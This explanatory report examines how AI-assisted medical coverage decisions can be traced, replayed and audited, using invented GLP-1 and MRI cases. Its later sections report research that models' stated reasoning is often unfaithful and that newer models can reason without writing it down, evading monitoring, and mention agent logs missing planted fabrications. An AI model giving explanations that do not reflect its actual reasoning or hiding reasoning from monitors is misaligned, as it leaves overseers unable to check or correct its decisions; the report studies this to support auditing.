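# Tracing AI-assisted medical and insurance decisions to the code that made them

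## What is a traceable decision in medical and insurance work?

A decision about medical coverage is traceable when someone who had no part in it can work back from the result to the rule, the patient facts, the software and the people that produced it. In the United States, insurers and public programmes make millions of coverage decisions each year, many of them with the help of software.

Insurers make these decisions at several points. In prior authorization, an insurer decides whether to cover a requested treatment before the patient receives it. In claims review, which usually comes after treatment, the insurer decides whether to pay the bill and how much to pay. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), from the health-policy research organisation KFF, also describes concurrent review, which takes place during care. People in the field often call all of these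 utilization review when medical necessity is at issue.

Medical necessity is the test of whether a treatment is appropriate for a particular patient under the plan's criteria. It has no single legal wording, and neither statute nor regulation defines it for Medicaid, the joint federal and state programme for people with low incomes. MACPAC's *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), a chapter by the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, therefore uses a working definition: care that is reasonable and needed to diagnose, treat or prevent an illness or injury, and that falls within a covered benefit.

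Coverage criteria are the written conditions under which a plan or programme pays. In Medicare Advantage, where private plans deliver Medicare benefits, the criteria come first from Medicare's statutes, regulations and coverage determinations. A plan may write its own criteria only where those sources are incomplete, and it must post its criteria publicly, according to *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024), a memo from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare.

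A plan makes an adverse determination when it refuses a request or approves less than the clinician asked for. Some refusals are made for administrative reasons, such as an incomplete form or a clinician outside the plan's network. Refusals on grounds of medical necessity are harder to audit because a person or software has to compare a patient's record with a written standard.

### An invented denial

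Suppose a woman with a body mass index (BMI) of 33 asks, through her doctor, for a GLP-1 drug, one of a class prescribed for diabetes and weight loss. Her plan covers the drug for anyone with type 2 diabetes, which she does not have. It also covers the drug for patients with a BMI of at least 30 if a required earlier treatment has failed, a requirement known as step therapy. Her chart has one sentence about earlier treatment, which records that two years ago she stopped another drug after six weeks because of vomiting. She then receives a letter stating that the request "does not meet criteria".

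The patient is fictional. The rule comes from a worked example by Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Compiled AI*, a study of software in which an AI model writes the decision code in advance. An auditor who picked up her file would want to know:

- Which criterion did she fail?
- Does the policy treat stopping a drug because of side effects as a failure of step therapy?
- Which version of the rule was in force that day?
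- What value did the software hold for step therapy, and which part of the chart did it come from?
- Did a clinician read the chart, or only the software's answer?
- Would the same file produce the same result today?

### Rules, predictive models and language models

The word "algorithm" covers very different kinds of software. CMS distinguishes flow charts of if-then statements from predictive algorithms, and the distinction matters a good deal to an auditor.

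An if-then rule spells out its conditions. The GLP-1 rule has three lines: approve if the patient has type 2 diabetes; otherwise approve if BMI is at least 30 and step therapy has failed; otherwise deny. Anyone who has the policy can compare the rule with it.

A predictive model estimates an outcome from patterns in past data. CMS gives the example of a tool that predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. A Medicare Advantage plan may consult such a prediction but may not end the care on that basis alone. The model draws on other patients' histories, and no part of it has to correspond to a sentence in the coverage policy.

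A large language model (LLM) is an AI model, trained on text, that can read documents, answer questions and write code. Given the policy and the chart, an LLM could return a verdict on the GLP-1 request and a reason for it, but no person would have written the steps between the documents and the verdict.

Software is deterministic if the same version always gives the same output for the same input. If-then code is normally deterministic, but LLMs often are not, even at the setting meant to remove randomness from their choice of words. On a benchmark of software tasks at that setting, Trooskens and colleagues measured 100% repeatability for code that a model had written beforehand and 95% for a model answering each time.

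Predictive models can also be deterministic, so determinism does not distinguish them from rules. A fixed statistical formula that adds up weighted patient characteristics returns the same score for the same patient every time. An auditor can repeat the arithmetic and still not learn which coverage criterion the patient failed, because the formula may contain no criteria.

### Three places where AI can sit

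When a model decides each case, it receives the request and approves it, refers it to a clinician, or denies it. The decision can then be traced to the model, but mostly no further. One state official told MACPAC that AI can't be audited the way traditional prior authorization can, because it is a black box. Interviewees whose tools make decisions told MACPAC that those tools only approve requests or refer them to a clinician, and that people make all adverse determinations on medical grounds.

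When a model reads a chart, it turns free text into the structured facts that a rule needs, a task called extraction. In the GLP-1 example, an LLM fills in four fields: diabetes diagnosis, latest A1C (a measure of blood sugar), BMI, and whether step therapy has failed. Ordinary code does the rest. This is a bounded model call, meaning one narrow task whose trigger and output format the developers fixed in advance. MACPAC found that some states already use generative AI to convert submitted documents into structured data.

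The arrangement makes the logic easy to follow, but it can move a judgement to an earlier stage. In the invented case, whether vomiting after six weeks counts as "failure" depends partly on the policy, but the model writes "true" or "false" in a field before any rule has run.

In what Trooskens and colleagues call compiled AI, an LLM drafts if-then code from a specification before any cases are processed. Once the code passes a set of tests, the released version runs on every case without using the model to make the decision. This is fixed code, a versioned program of explicit rules that does not change between cases. In their GLP-1 design, AI writes the code and reads the chart, while the code determines approval or denial.

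There is still little evidence for this third arrangement in health coverage. The researchers tested it on 400 function-calling tasks and 5,680 invoices, but they offer the prior authorization workflow as an illustration and report no results from real requests. Their code also issues the denial with no clinician in between, and MACPAC's interviewees described their own systems differently.

### How common automation is

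The most familiar figure for AI use among health insurers comes from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the standard-setting body of the state insurance regulators. Sixteen states surveyed 93 health insurers between November 2024 and January 2025, and 78 of them (84%) reported using AI or machine learning, as NAIC (2025) announced. Most of the 78 were probably large, since the states chose insurers by premium income or market share. The figure covers every part of the business, including marketing, but leaves out a great deal of automation. The definition in NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* excludes standard algorithms that follow preset rules, so an insurer running only if-then code would not count as a user.

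Prior authorization was the area where insurers least often had AI in production, at 29%, according to *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025). The memo's author is the Pennsylvania commissioner who chaired the survey work. The 29% appears to mean 18 of the 62 companies that had or planned some use there, not 29% of all 93. Among the 76 insurers selling individual policies, 52 (68%) were using, planning or exploring AI to review requests for approval, and 9 (12%) to review them for denial. The answers are not fully consistent, because 29 of those 52 described their approval tools as already in production, which is more than the apparent total of 18. The survey data are also almost two years old, and current use is probably higher.

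MACPAC counts both AI and rules-based algorithms as automation. It interviewed states and managed care plans, which are companies that run Medicaid coverage under contract to a state, about their use of automation. All of them reported using it, most often rules-based algorithms that apply clinical criteria to determine medical necessity. The interviews cannot give a national rate, but they indicate that automated review in Medicaid still typically uses written rules, some of which have been in use far longer than the newer AI tools.

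### The chain that an audit follows

*From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) cites an international software standard that defines traceability as the degree to which separate items in a project can be linked, such as a requirement and the test that verifies it. Writers on accountability require more than these links. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term to mean the ability to reconstruct which artifacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) extends it to how and why the system was created.

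For a coverage decision, these ideas translate into a chain of six links.

| Link | What the auditor needs to find | How it might break in the GLP-1 case |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text | The criteria in force on the day | The policy is silent on whether side effects count as failure |
| Code version | The exact rule that ran, and the policy passage behind it | The plan revised its policy in March and its code in May |
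| Patient facts | Each value the rule used, and its place in the chart | The step-therapy field reads "false", with no pointer to the note about vomiting |
| Execution | The path the program took through the rule | The log holds the result but not the condition that failed |
| Human review | Who reviewed the case, what they saw and what they decided | A clinician signed after seeing only a summary |
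| Notice to the patient | The reason the patient received | The letter names no criterion |

A plan can contain all six items without connecting them. Even the short published example leaves one connection unclear. Its specification calls for a check that BMI is between 10 and 100, but the printed code checks A1C instead. The BMI check may be in the extraction step, whose code the researchers do not print, so an auditor would have to ask them where it is.

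The chain also usually passes through more than one company. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) summarises research on "decision provenance", which holds that accountability requires following data between organisations as well as inspecting the model. In health insurance, for example, 65 of the 78 insurers using AI in the NAIC survey relied on outside companies for some or all of its development. Patient advocates told MACPAC that payers often cite intellectual property when advocates ask to examine the tools.

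Auditing standards, as Azarang summarises them, treat asking people what happened as weak evidence, which auditors should combine with inspecting the records or repeating the work. They also treat undocumented work as not done. For software, repeating the work means replaying the decision by running the recorded version on the recorded inputs to see whether the result is the same. This is possible only if the insurer kept both. In the NAIC survey, 62 of 84 insurers reported having practices for secure, safe and robust AI in prior authorization, a heading that included decision traceability. Because the question also covered security and privacy, the number of insurers that could replay a denial cannot be determined from the answers.

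### Traceable, repeatable, explainable, correct

"Traceable" does not imply the other three, though people often use it as if it did. Suppose the auditor of the GLP-1 denial finds the policy, the code version, the "false" in the step-therapy field, the line that tested it and the name of the clinician who signed. The decision is traceable, but if the policy counts intolerance of a drug as failure, the decision is also wrong, because the model misread the note. Automatic checks on the field's format would not have caught this error, since "false" is a valid entry. Trooskens and colleagues acknowledge that such checks catch structural errors but miss values that are well formed and untrue.

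The code will deny the request every time it runs on the same stored facts. If the process starts again from the chart, however, the model may interpret the sentence about vomiting differently and write "true". An insurer that calls its process repeatable should therefore specify which part it means.

A decision is explainable if somebody can give reasons for it that a person can understand, but those reasons need not describe what actually happened. MACPAC lists drafting denial rationales among the uses of generative AI, and an LLM could easily write the patient a clear paragraph about insufficient evidence of earlier treatment, whether or not the program stopped on that condition. Conversely, a full technical trace may consist of a line number and a "false", which explains very little to the person who wanted the drug.

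A decision is correct if it is what the policy requires given the true facts, whether or not the policy is medically sound. A correct decision can leave no trace, as when an experienced reviewer approves a request after a phone call and writes nothing down. Decisions can also be consistently wrong. One patient advocate told MACPAC about discovering a critical coding error in a state's prior authorization algorithm, which had led to denials of care for large numbers of people.

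## What has to be recorded to reconstruct a decision?

A decision record stores the facts, versions, steps and human actions that someone would need to reconstruct a decision later. An insurer has to save most of this when the decision is made, because policies, software and patient charts change afterwards.

The last step in the GLP-1 example program published by Trooskens and colleagues writes only two items to an audit log: the decision and the label "v1.0" for the logic. They state that every decision traces to a specific line of code. Someone who knew the patient's diagnosis, BMI and step-therapy value could work out which line it was, but the log entry contains none of those values.

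### The record of one MRI request

A second invented case can illustrate a fuller record. A plan covers an MRI scan of the lower spine if the patient has had at least six weeks of treatment, such as physical therapy, or has a warning symptom, such as new weakness in a leg. A man begins physical therapy on 2 March 2026. His doctor requests the scan on 6 April, five weeks later, and his chart lists no warning symptom. The program finds that he does not meet the criteria and sends the request to a clinician, who denies it.

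| Field | Entry in the MRI record |
|---|---|
| Request | Request number; received 6 April 2026 |
| Input values and sources | Treatment began 2 March (therapy note, page 3); warning symptom "false" (list of documents searched) |
| Policy | Spinal imaging policy, version 7, effective 1 January 2026 |
| Code | Commit and build hash |
| Lookup tables | Treatments that count, version 12; warning symptoms, version 5 |
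| Model call | Model version, settings, prompt, chart text supplied, output returned |
| Branch taken | Symptom test failed; six-week test failed; result "criteria not met" |
| Reviewer's action | Clinician's name, the material on screen, decision to deny, time |
| Reason sent | Full text of the letter and its date |

The warning-symptom entry is harder to support than the treatment date. The date comes from a sentence in the chart, whereas "false" usually means that the search found no mention of a warning symptom. Without a list of the documents searched, an auditor can't tell whether the symptom was absent or the page that mentioned it was missing.

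The record needs both a commit, which is a saved state of the source text, and a build hash, which is a short fingerprint of the runnable program made from it, because an organisation can approve one version and run another. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of American voting systems. Many jurisdictions require certified software, but in many cases updated, uncertified versions have replaced it under pressure for fixes and new features. Tools such as in-toto, which *AIREP* (2026) discusses, let outsiders verify the steps from source text to finished program. Who or what wrote the code belongs in a separate record.

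Lookup tables need their own version numbers because staff can often edit them without releasing new code. If someone adds home exercise to the list of treatments that count, the same program may give the same patient a different answer. The record also has to include the model's output, because the vendor may have withdrawn the model by the time anyone asks about the decision.

*Auditable medical AI in surgery* (Mastari, 2026) proposes a similar list for surgical software and usefully adds that when the software declines to answer, the record should include what triggered the refusal. The equivalent in a coverage program is the reason for passing a case to a person. Mastari runs a company that develops such specifications and reports no test of the list.

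### Replay and what breaks it

Replaying the MRI decision with the recorded build and inputs may not reproduce it if the program also reads anything from its environment that was not recorded.

Using the current date in a calculation is a common reason that a replay gives a different decision. If the program counts the weeks from the start of treatment to today's date, a replay on 1 June counts 13 weeks and approves the scan. The program should take the date of the request as an input instead.

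Random numbers can also make a decision impossible to reproduce. Kroll and colleagues report that the software for the US diversity visa lottery took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so no later run could reproduce the draw. They recommend recording a seed, a single random value from which the program calculates all the others. An insurer would need to do the same if it picked requests at random for human review.

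In insurance, changed tables and outside services are more likely to cause problems. A replay tests a different case if it uses today's list of treatments, checks the man's current cover in a membership database, or sends his chart to an LLM again. An insurer could try to preserve the whole computing environment, but Kroll and colleagues call that solution unwieldy.

Durable-execution systems save much less. They run processes with many steps and can resume them after a crash. One of the best known is Temporal, on which Trooskens and colleagues built their design. Developers write the deterministic sequence of steps as a "workflow" and put calls to databases, LLMs and other outside services into separate "activities". Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* sets out what happens after a crash:

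1. During the original run, the system saves the starting input and the result of each completed activity in an event history.
2. The machine running the workflow fails partway through.
3. Another machine fetches the history and runs the workflow code again from the top. Where the code calls an activity that has already finished, the machine uses the stored result and does not repeat the call.
4. Once the code passes the end of the history, the machine makes real calls again.

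Mistral AI documents the same mechanism for its workflow product. In the MRI case, the replay would use the stored treatment date and the stored "false", even if an LLM would read the chart differently today.

The workflow code itself must still be deterministic. In Temporal's example of a failure, a program waits four hours if a random number is 50 or more. The first run draws 84 and starts a timer. The replay draws 14 and skips the timer, so it no longer matches the history and cannot continue. Temporal's slide deck *Ensuring Deterministic Execution in Modern Language Runtimes* adds less visible causes, such as parallel threads, collections read in no fixed order, and settings that differ between machines.

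Temporal designed this check for recovery, and it is too loose for an audit because it matches activities by type and identifier without comparing their arguments or results. In the GLP-1 program, the decision is an argument to the logging activity. Suppose a developer raises the BMI threshold from 30 to 35 and replays an old approval for a patient with a BMI of 32. The new code produces a denial, but it calls the same logging activity in the same place, so that step raises no error. An auditor therefore has to compare the recorded decision with the replayed one.

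Storage time is another limit. Temporal's cloud service keeps histories for 30 days by default and 90 at most, according to Temporal's *System limits*, while the law requires insurers to keep records for years. Customers can export finished histories to their own storage, but the export may miss workflows that closed before it was switched on, according to Temporal's *Workflow History Export*. It also switches off automatically after failing for seven days in a row. The exported file contains the inputs and results but not the program, which the insurer must archive separately.

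### Finding the lines that produced the result

After a successful replay of a long program, dynamic program slicing can find which lines mattered. *Dynamic Program Slicing* (Agrawal and Horgan, 1990) defines a dynamic slice as all the statements that actually affect the value of a variable for a given input. The older static slice contains every statement that might affect it for any input. In the paper's first example, a program calculates a value in one of three ways, depending on whether its input is negative, zero or positive. The static slice has six statements. For an input of −1, the dynamic slice has three: the line that reads the input, the test for a negative number and the calculation that follows.

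The MRI rule might look like this as a program:

```
 1  weeks  = full weeks of treatment before the request date
 2  flag   = warning symptom (true or false)
 3  urgent = request marked urgent (true or false)
 4  if flag:
 5      result = "approve"
 6  else if weeks >= 6:
 7      result = "approve"
    else:
 8      result = "criteria not met"
 9  if urgent:
10      queue = "same day"
    else:
11      queue = "standard"
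```

Slicing software records each dependency as the program runs and then works backwards from the result. For this patient it starts at line 8. The program reached line 8 because the test on line 6 failed, and it reached line 6 because the test on line 4 failed. Those two tests used the values from lines 1 and 2. The dynamic slice is therefore lines 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8. A static slice would add lines 5 and 7, the approvals that this patient did not get. Lines 3 and 9 to 11 are in neither slice because they only choose a queue. For a patient with a warning symptom, the dynamic slice would be lines 2, 4 and 5, and the length of treatment would not affect the decision.

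Agrawal and Horgan report that this method always gives accurate slices for programs without loops, so it is enough for a rule like this one. Programs with loops need more elaborate record-keeping.

The slice also narrows the search for the smallest change of fact that would reverse the result, because it contains only two facts about the patient. With everything else unchanged, either one more week of treatment or a warning symptom would lead to approval. Proof of treatment from 23 February, one week earlier, would therefore be enough for an appeal.

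An accurate slice can still mislead. Agrawal and Horgan point out that the fault may be something missing from the slice, such as a test the programmer forgot. If the policy also covered patients with a history of cancer but the code had no check for it, the slice would contain nothing about cancer. An auditor would find the omission only by comparing the slice with the policy.

### Tamper-evident logs

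All of this assumes that nobody has altered the record since the decision. A hash chain makes later alterations detectable. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short string of fixed length, and nobody has a practical way to find a second text that gives the same string. In a simplified version of the formula in *Mandato* (2026), a design for logging the actions of AI agents, the hash of record *i* is:

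hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the record, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous record's hash, and ‖ means joining the two end to end. If the MRI denial is record 500 and someone changes its treatment date, h₅₀₀ no longer matches, and neither does any later hash. Everyone who checks the chain must write the records in exactly the same format, as Mastari notes, because even an extra space changes the hash.

A person who controls the storage could edit a record and then recalculate the whole chain. *AuditWeave* (2026) acknowledges this weakness and suggests periodically sending the latest hash to an independent timestamping service. A simple chain check can also miss deletions at the end of the log. The check in *PerceptFence* (2026), a system for AI assistants that watch a shared screen, accepts a log with its latest entries deleted, and even an empty log. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*,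 Crosby and Wallach require the party keeping the log to prove on demand that individual entries are still present and that the log is consistent with its earlier state. Their method depends on auditors requesting these proofs.

A hash with an outside timestamp proves that a record existed by a certain time and has not changed since. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) states that a hash does not by itself prove authorship, authorisation, truthfulness or correctness. If an LLM overlooked a warning symptom in the chart and recorded "false" for it, the hash chain protects that wrong value as well as it would a correct one.

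Sources disagree about whether such a log can be shown to be complete. *Mandato* holds that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) argues that no signature or hash chain can reveal an event that the operator never recorded. The two are compatible if *Mandato* means only that no entry has disappeared since the last checkpoint, but that guarantee is little help to a patient whose denial was never logged. *Auditable Claims* also cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the AI agent software's own log caught none of them, while a log kept outside that software caught all 28. In health coverage, doctors' own lists of submitted requests could serve as the outside log, since comparing them with the insurer's log would reveal any request without a decision record.

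### Is it enough to publish the source code?

Kroll and colleagues argue that publishing an automated decision system's code is neither sufficient nor necessary for holding the system to account.

They argue that publishing source code is not sufficient. Most people cannot read it, and even experts struggle to predict from it how a program will behave. With machine learning, the code may reveal only the learning method, not the rule it produced. These objections matter little for an eleven-line MRI rule, but another applies even to simple rules. A person who has read the published rule can still wonder whether the organisation used it in their case.

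"Accountable Algorithms" argues that an organisation need not publish its code, because cryptography can let outsiders check a decision without seeing the code. They would check for "procedural regularity", which means that the organisation applies the same announced rules to everyone. The organisation should fix those rules before it knows whose cases they will decide, and anyone with the rules and the inputs should be able to reproduce each result.

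The first tool is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The insurer computes a short string from its code and an opening key, then publishes the string and keeps the code and key secret. The string reveals nothing about the code, and the insurer has no practical way to find different code that matches it. If a court later orders disclosure, the insurer hands over the code and key, and the court checks them against the published string. If the insurer claims to have lost them, Kroll and colleagues suggest that the court could assume the worst about their contents.

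The second tool, a zero-knowledge proof, lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The insurer publishes separate commitments to the code, the patient's facts and the result. It then proves that the committed code, run on the committed facts, gives the committed result. Anyone can confirm, without seeing his chart, that the man with back pain faced the same rule as other patients by checking that the commitment to the code is the same in every case.

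The proof does not show whether the facts are true. If the insurer commits to a figure of five weeks of treatment when the man has had seven, the proof still succeeds. According to the article, the methods can also be inefficient for some applications. A regular procedure can still carry out a bad policy. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to the article, adds that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes often lie in wider social processes rather than in the code.

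Secret rules are harder to justify in health coverage than in Kroll and colleagues' examples of tax audits and airport screening, where people could exploit a published rule. Medicare Advantage plans already have to post their criteria, so the cryptography would mainly help protect patients' information and outside vendors' code.

### Full records and patient privacy

The most useful record of a decision includes passages from the patient's chart, the prompt that contained them, and the model's reply. This also makes it the most intrusive record, and each stored copy is another place this information can leak from.

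One response is to store less. *PerceptFence* keeps details of each decision but not the raw text or speech behind it. With such a log, a reviewer could identify the rule and the branch in the MRI case, but could not discover that the model had misread the therapy note.

*Mandato* replaces sensitive values with hash commitments, so the operator can disclose a value later without keeping personal data in bulk in the log. The MRI record could hold a page reference and a commitment to the sentence about therapy, while the hospital keeps the chart. An ordinary hash would protect short entries poorly, since anyone could hash every number from 0 to 52 and see which one matched the weeks of treatment. The kind of commitment Kroll and colleagues describe prevents this if its key stays secret. If the hospital later amends the note, the commitment can show that the text has changed but cannot restore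 the old wording.

There is a strong case for keeping the full text for denials on medical grounds, because a patient can lose treatment over a misread sentence and may need that sentence to appeal. For routine approvals, keeping a sample might be enough to measure how often the model misreads charts.

Encryption reduces the exposure of patient data while preserving the evidence. Temporal lets customers encrypt the inputs and results in a history, so someone without the key can see the order of the steps but not the patient's details. The insurer has to keep the keys for as long as it may need the records. Afterward, it can destroy the keys, which makes the details unreadable but leaves a hash chain over the encrypted records intact.

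## Why is fixed code easier to audit than a model's output?

A good decision record lets an auditor reconstruct one case. To judge the software as a whole, the auditor also has to know how it treats other cases, such as the same patient with one more week of treatment. If the software uses explicit rules, the auditor can work this out by reading them, even before the software has decided any cases, whereas an LLM has to be tested on cases to find out what it decides.

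### Listing every case

The MRI program's coverage decision depends on whether the patient has a warning symptom and whether treatment has lasted at least six weeks. Each condition is either true or false, so there are four possible cases.

| Warning symptom | Six weeks of treatment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Approve |
| Yes | No | Approve |
| No | Yes | Approve |
| No | No | Criteria not met |

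Each further yes-or-no condition doubles the number of cases. Ten conditions give 1,024 cases (2¹⁰), and an ordinary computer can run a short program on all of them in less than a second. People must still decide the right answer for each case, which takes much longer. They can save time by grouping cases that follow the same branch. In the first two rows, the program doesn't use the length of treatment because the warning symptom already determines the result, so a reviewer can check those rows together.

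Numeric inputs need slightly more careful testing. If the program accepts any whole number of weeks from 0 to 52, with or without a warning symptom, there are 106 cases, and a tester can still run them all. A measurement with decimals, such as BMI, has too many possible values to test each one, so the tester can choose values just below, at and just above each threshold. This works because the tester can see the thresholds in the code, which treats all values between adjacent thresholds alike.

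Nobody can list the possible contents of a chart in the same way. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 1,000²⁰⁰ possible 200-word notes, a number written as 1 followed by 600 zeros. Nearly all are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test, so any test of a model that reads charts can cover only a sample of them.

An auditor can also infer less about untested cases from a sample of a model's outputs than from a sample of a program's. Two patients who follow the same branch of the MRI program must get the same result. An LLM may give different answers for two notes that mean the same thing, and irrelevant details can change its answer. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of 38 models on graduate economics problems, adding a red herring lowered average accuracy from 55% to 44%. The effect may differ for medical charts, but they also contain many details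 irrelevant to the criterion at issue. Such details cannot affect a fixed rule, which receives only the fields it needs, though they can still mislead a model that fills in those fields.

### Comparing two versions

Suppose the plan raises the MRI requirement from six weeks of treatment to eight. A standard programming tool shows the change like this:

```
-  else if weeks >= 6:
+  else if weeks >= 8:
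```

Running both versions on the 106 cases shows that exactly two results differ, those for patients without a warning symptom who have had six or seven weeks of treatment. A third difference would mean someone had made a mistake. The plan can also run both versions on last year's requests to see how many patients the new rule would have turned down.

Trooskens and colleagues point out that developers can apply other long-established checks to static code. These include security scanning, type checking (which finds values of the wrong kind), and regression testing (which repeats old tests after every change). An auditor can examine the results of these checks without access to the AI model that wrote the code.

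An LLM contains billions of numbers, called weights, and a new version may change nearly all of them. An auditor could not tell from a list of the changes which patients will now get a different answer. The insurer can run both models on a sample of requests, but it cannot rule out changes to answers outside the sample. Edits to a prompt are easier to read because they are ordinary sentences, but nobody can tell from reading them exactly which decisions they will change.

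### Why answers vary at temperature zero

An LLM writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a score for every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time, but on many services it does not.

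The trouble begins with arithmetic. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary on OpenAI's community forum, gives this example:

- (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0
- 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is lost because it is too small to register beside 10²⁰. An LLM computes its scores with very many additions, so doing them in a different order can change the scores slightly. This usually makes no difference, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the answer may change too.

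The order of the calculations changes mainly because the load on the server changes, according to an account that the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch rises and falls with traffic, and the order of the calculations depends on that size. A patient's result could therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment. A common earlier explanation was that graphics processors do many calculations at once and add up the results in whatever order they finish. According to the passages Willison quotes, however, a typical run of an LLM contains hardly any additions of this kind.

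Batch-invariant inference makes a model's output repeatable by doing each calculation in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines released code for it. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a page from a company that sells code-editing models, reports that 1,000 identical runs gave 80 different outputs before the change and that all matched afterwards. Morph puts the overhead at about 34%. To use the method, an insurer has to control the server software or find a vendor that offers batch-invariant inference.

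### How consistent current models are

Two older measurements still appear often in this debate. Trooskens and colleagues cite Ouyang and colleagues (2023) for "output variance" of 18–75% at temperature zero, and Atil and colleagues (2024) for accuracy differences of up to 15% between runs. Vendors have long since replaced the models in those studies, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

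*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, is a better guide to current models. The researchers wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When a family counted as passed only if the model answered every variant correctly on every repeated run, the same five models passed 85.8% of families on average, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

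These figures probably overstate the problem for routine paperwork, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one model in a test panel got it wrong at least once in four tries. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so models reading typed notes should do better, although scanned charts might cause more trouble. The gap between the two scores still applies to insurance. An insurer that tests each sample request once will get a figure like 97%, but it will not learn how often the same request, or a slightly reworded one, would have received the opposite decision.

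An auditor may want to distinguish a model that repeats the same wrong answer from one that wavers, but both fail under the exam's stricter score. *Wrong and More Confident* measured accuracy and consistency separately. The researchers put each problem to the models in five waves and calculated a consistency index of (5 − *a*)/5, where *a* is the number of times the answer changed. The index averaged 0.860 on the ordinary problems, or about 0.7 changes in five waves, and 0.867 with the red herring. The red herring lowered accuracy by almost 12 percentage points, but an auditor who measured only consistency would have seen no sign of it.

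### Repeating a result without a readable rule

Suppose an insurer keeps one version of a model, runs it with batch-invariant software and uses it to decide the GLP-1 request. The same chart then produces the same denial every time, so an auditor can replay the model's part of the decision as well as the code's. The auditor can also experiment, for example by removing one sentence from the chart and running the model again to see whether the result changes.

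Batch-invariant inference makes a model's output repeatable, but it does not turn the model's arithmetic into a rule that an auditor can read. The auditor still cannot look up the criterion that the patient failed.

Interpretability researchers try to supply the second by working out what happens inside neural networks, such as LLMs. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team at the AI company Anthropic used to aim mainly to understand these models' mechanisms fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year it has moved towards work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as Smith and colleagues reported in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Both teams still work on interpretability,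 but if two of the leading groups have turned from complete explanations to more limited goals, an insurer should not plan on having a complete explanation soon.

Some researchers are more hopeful. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most of the neurons, or basic units, in models with up to trillions of weights, but presents this as a working hypothesis. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also find individual neurons easier to interpret than earlier work had assumed. When they used neurons to detect harmful text, the neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

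If Cammarata is right, an auditor might one day be able to follow how a note about vomiting led a model to a denial. The auditor would then have to translate the activity of many neurons into the terms of the coverage policy, whereas well-written if-then code is already in those terms.

### A model's own account of its reasoning

Asking the model for its reasons is much easier. Many LLMs now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A chain of thought can look much like a reviewer's notes, and an insurer could store it in the decision record. It is faithful if it reflects the reasoning that produced the answer.

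*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested this on 16 models by deleting one sentence of the reasoning at a time and checking whether the answer changed. The researchers also gave the model each sentence alone, and shuffled the order. On two tasks, judging a text's sentiment and solving school mathematics problems, most of the general-purpose models wrote steps the study calls "decorative", because removing them rarely changed the answer. Models trained specifically to reason did better. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 54% of the steps in the mathematics problems were necessary.

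A sentence can fail this test and still be honest, as when a reviewer gives two reasons for a denial and either would have been enough. The models tested are also no longer the newest. Still, an insurer could easily adapt the method. If a model denies the GLP-1 request and writes that the chart shows no failed step therapy, a tester could delete that sentence from the reasoning and let the model finish again. If the model still denies the request, the stated reason may not have caused the denial.

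Coherence is a poor guide to whether a model's explanation is correctly reasoned. When models had to explain their answers, *Wrong and More Confident* rated 86% of the explanations as coherent but only 58% as correctly reasoned. Length is also a poor guide. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of openly available reasoning models, cites earlier work by Chen and colleagues in which unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer.

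Newer models may make the problem worse. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI, studies how well models can solve problems without writing down their reasoning and how far they can control what they write. The researchers found that several ordinary ways of improving a model increase one or the other. They call both measures imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

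This research is mainly about catching dangerous behaviour and did not test coverage decisions. The same difficulty applies to them, however, since a model that can do more of its reasoning without writing it down can also reach a denial that way. Insurers can't easily compare vendors on this because, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but use different methods, and Google DeepMind does not report such tests systematically in its safety framework reports.

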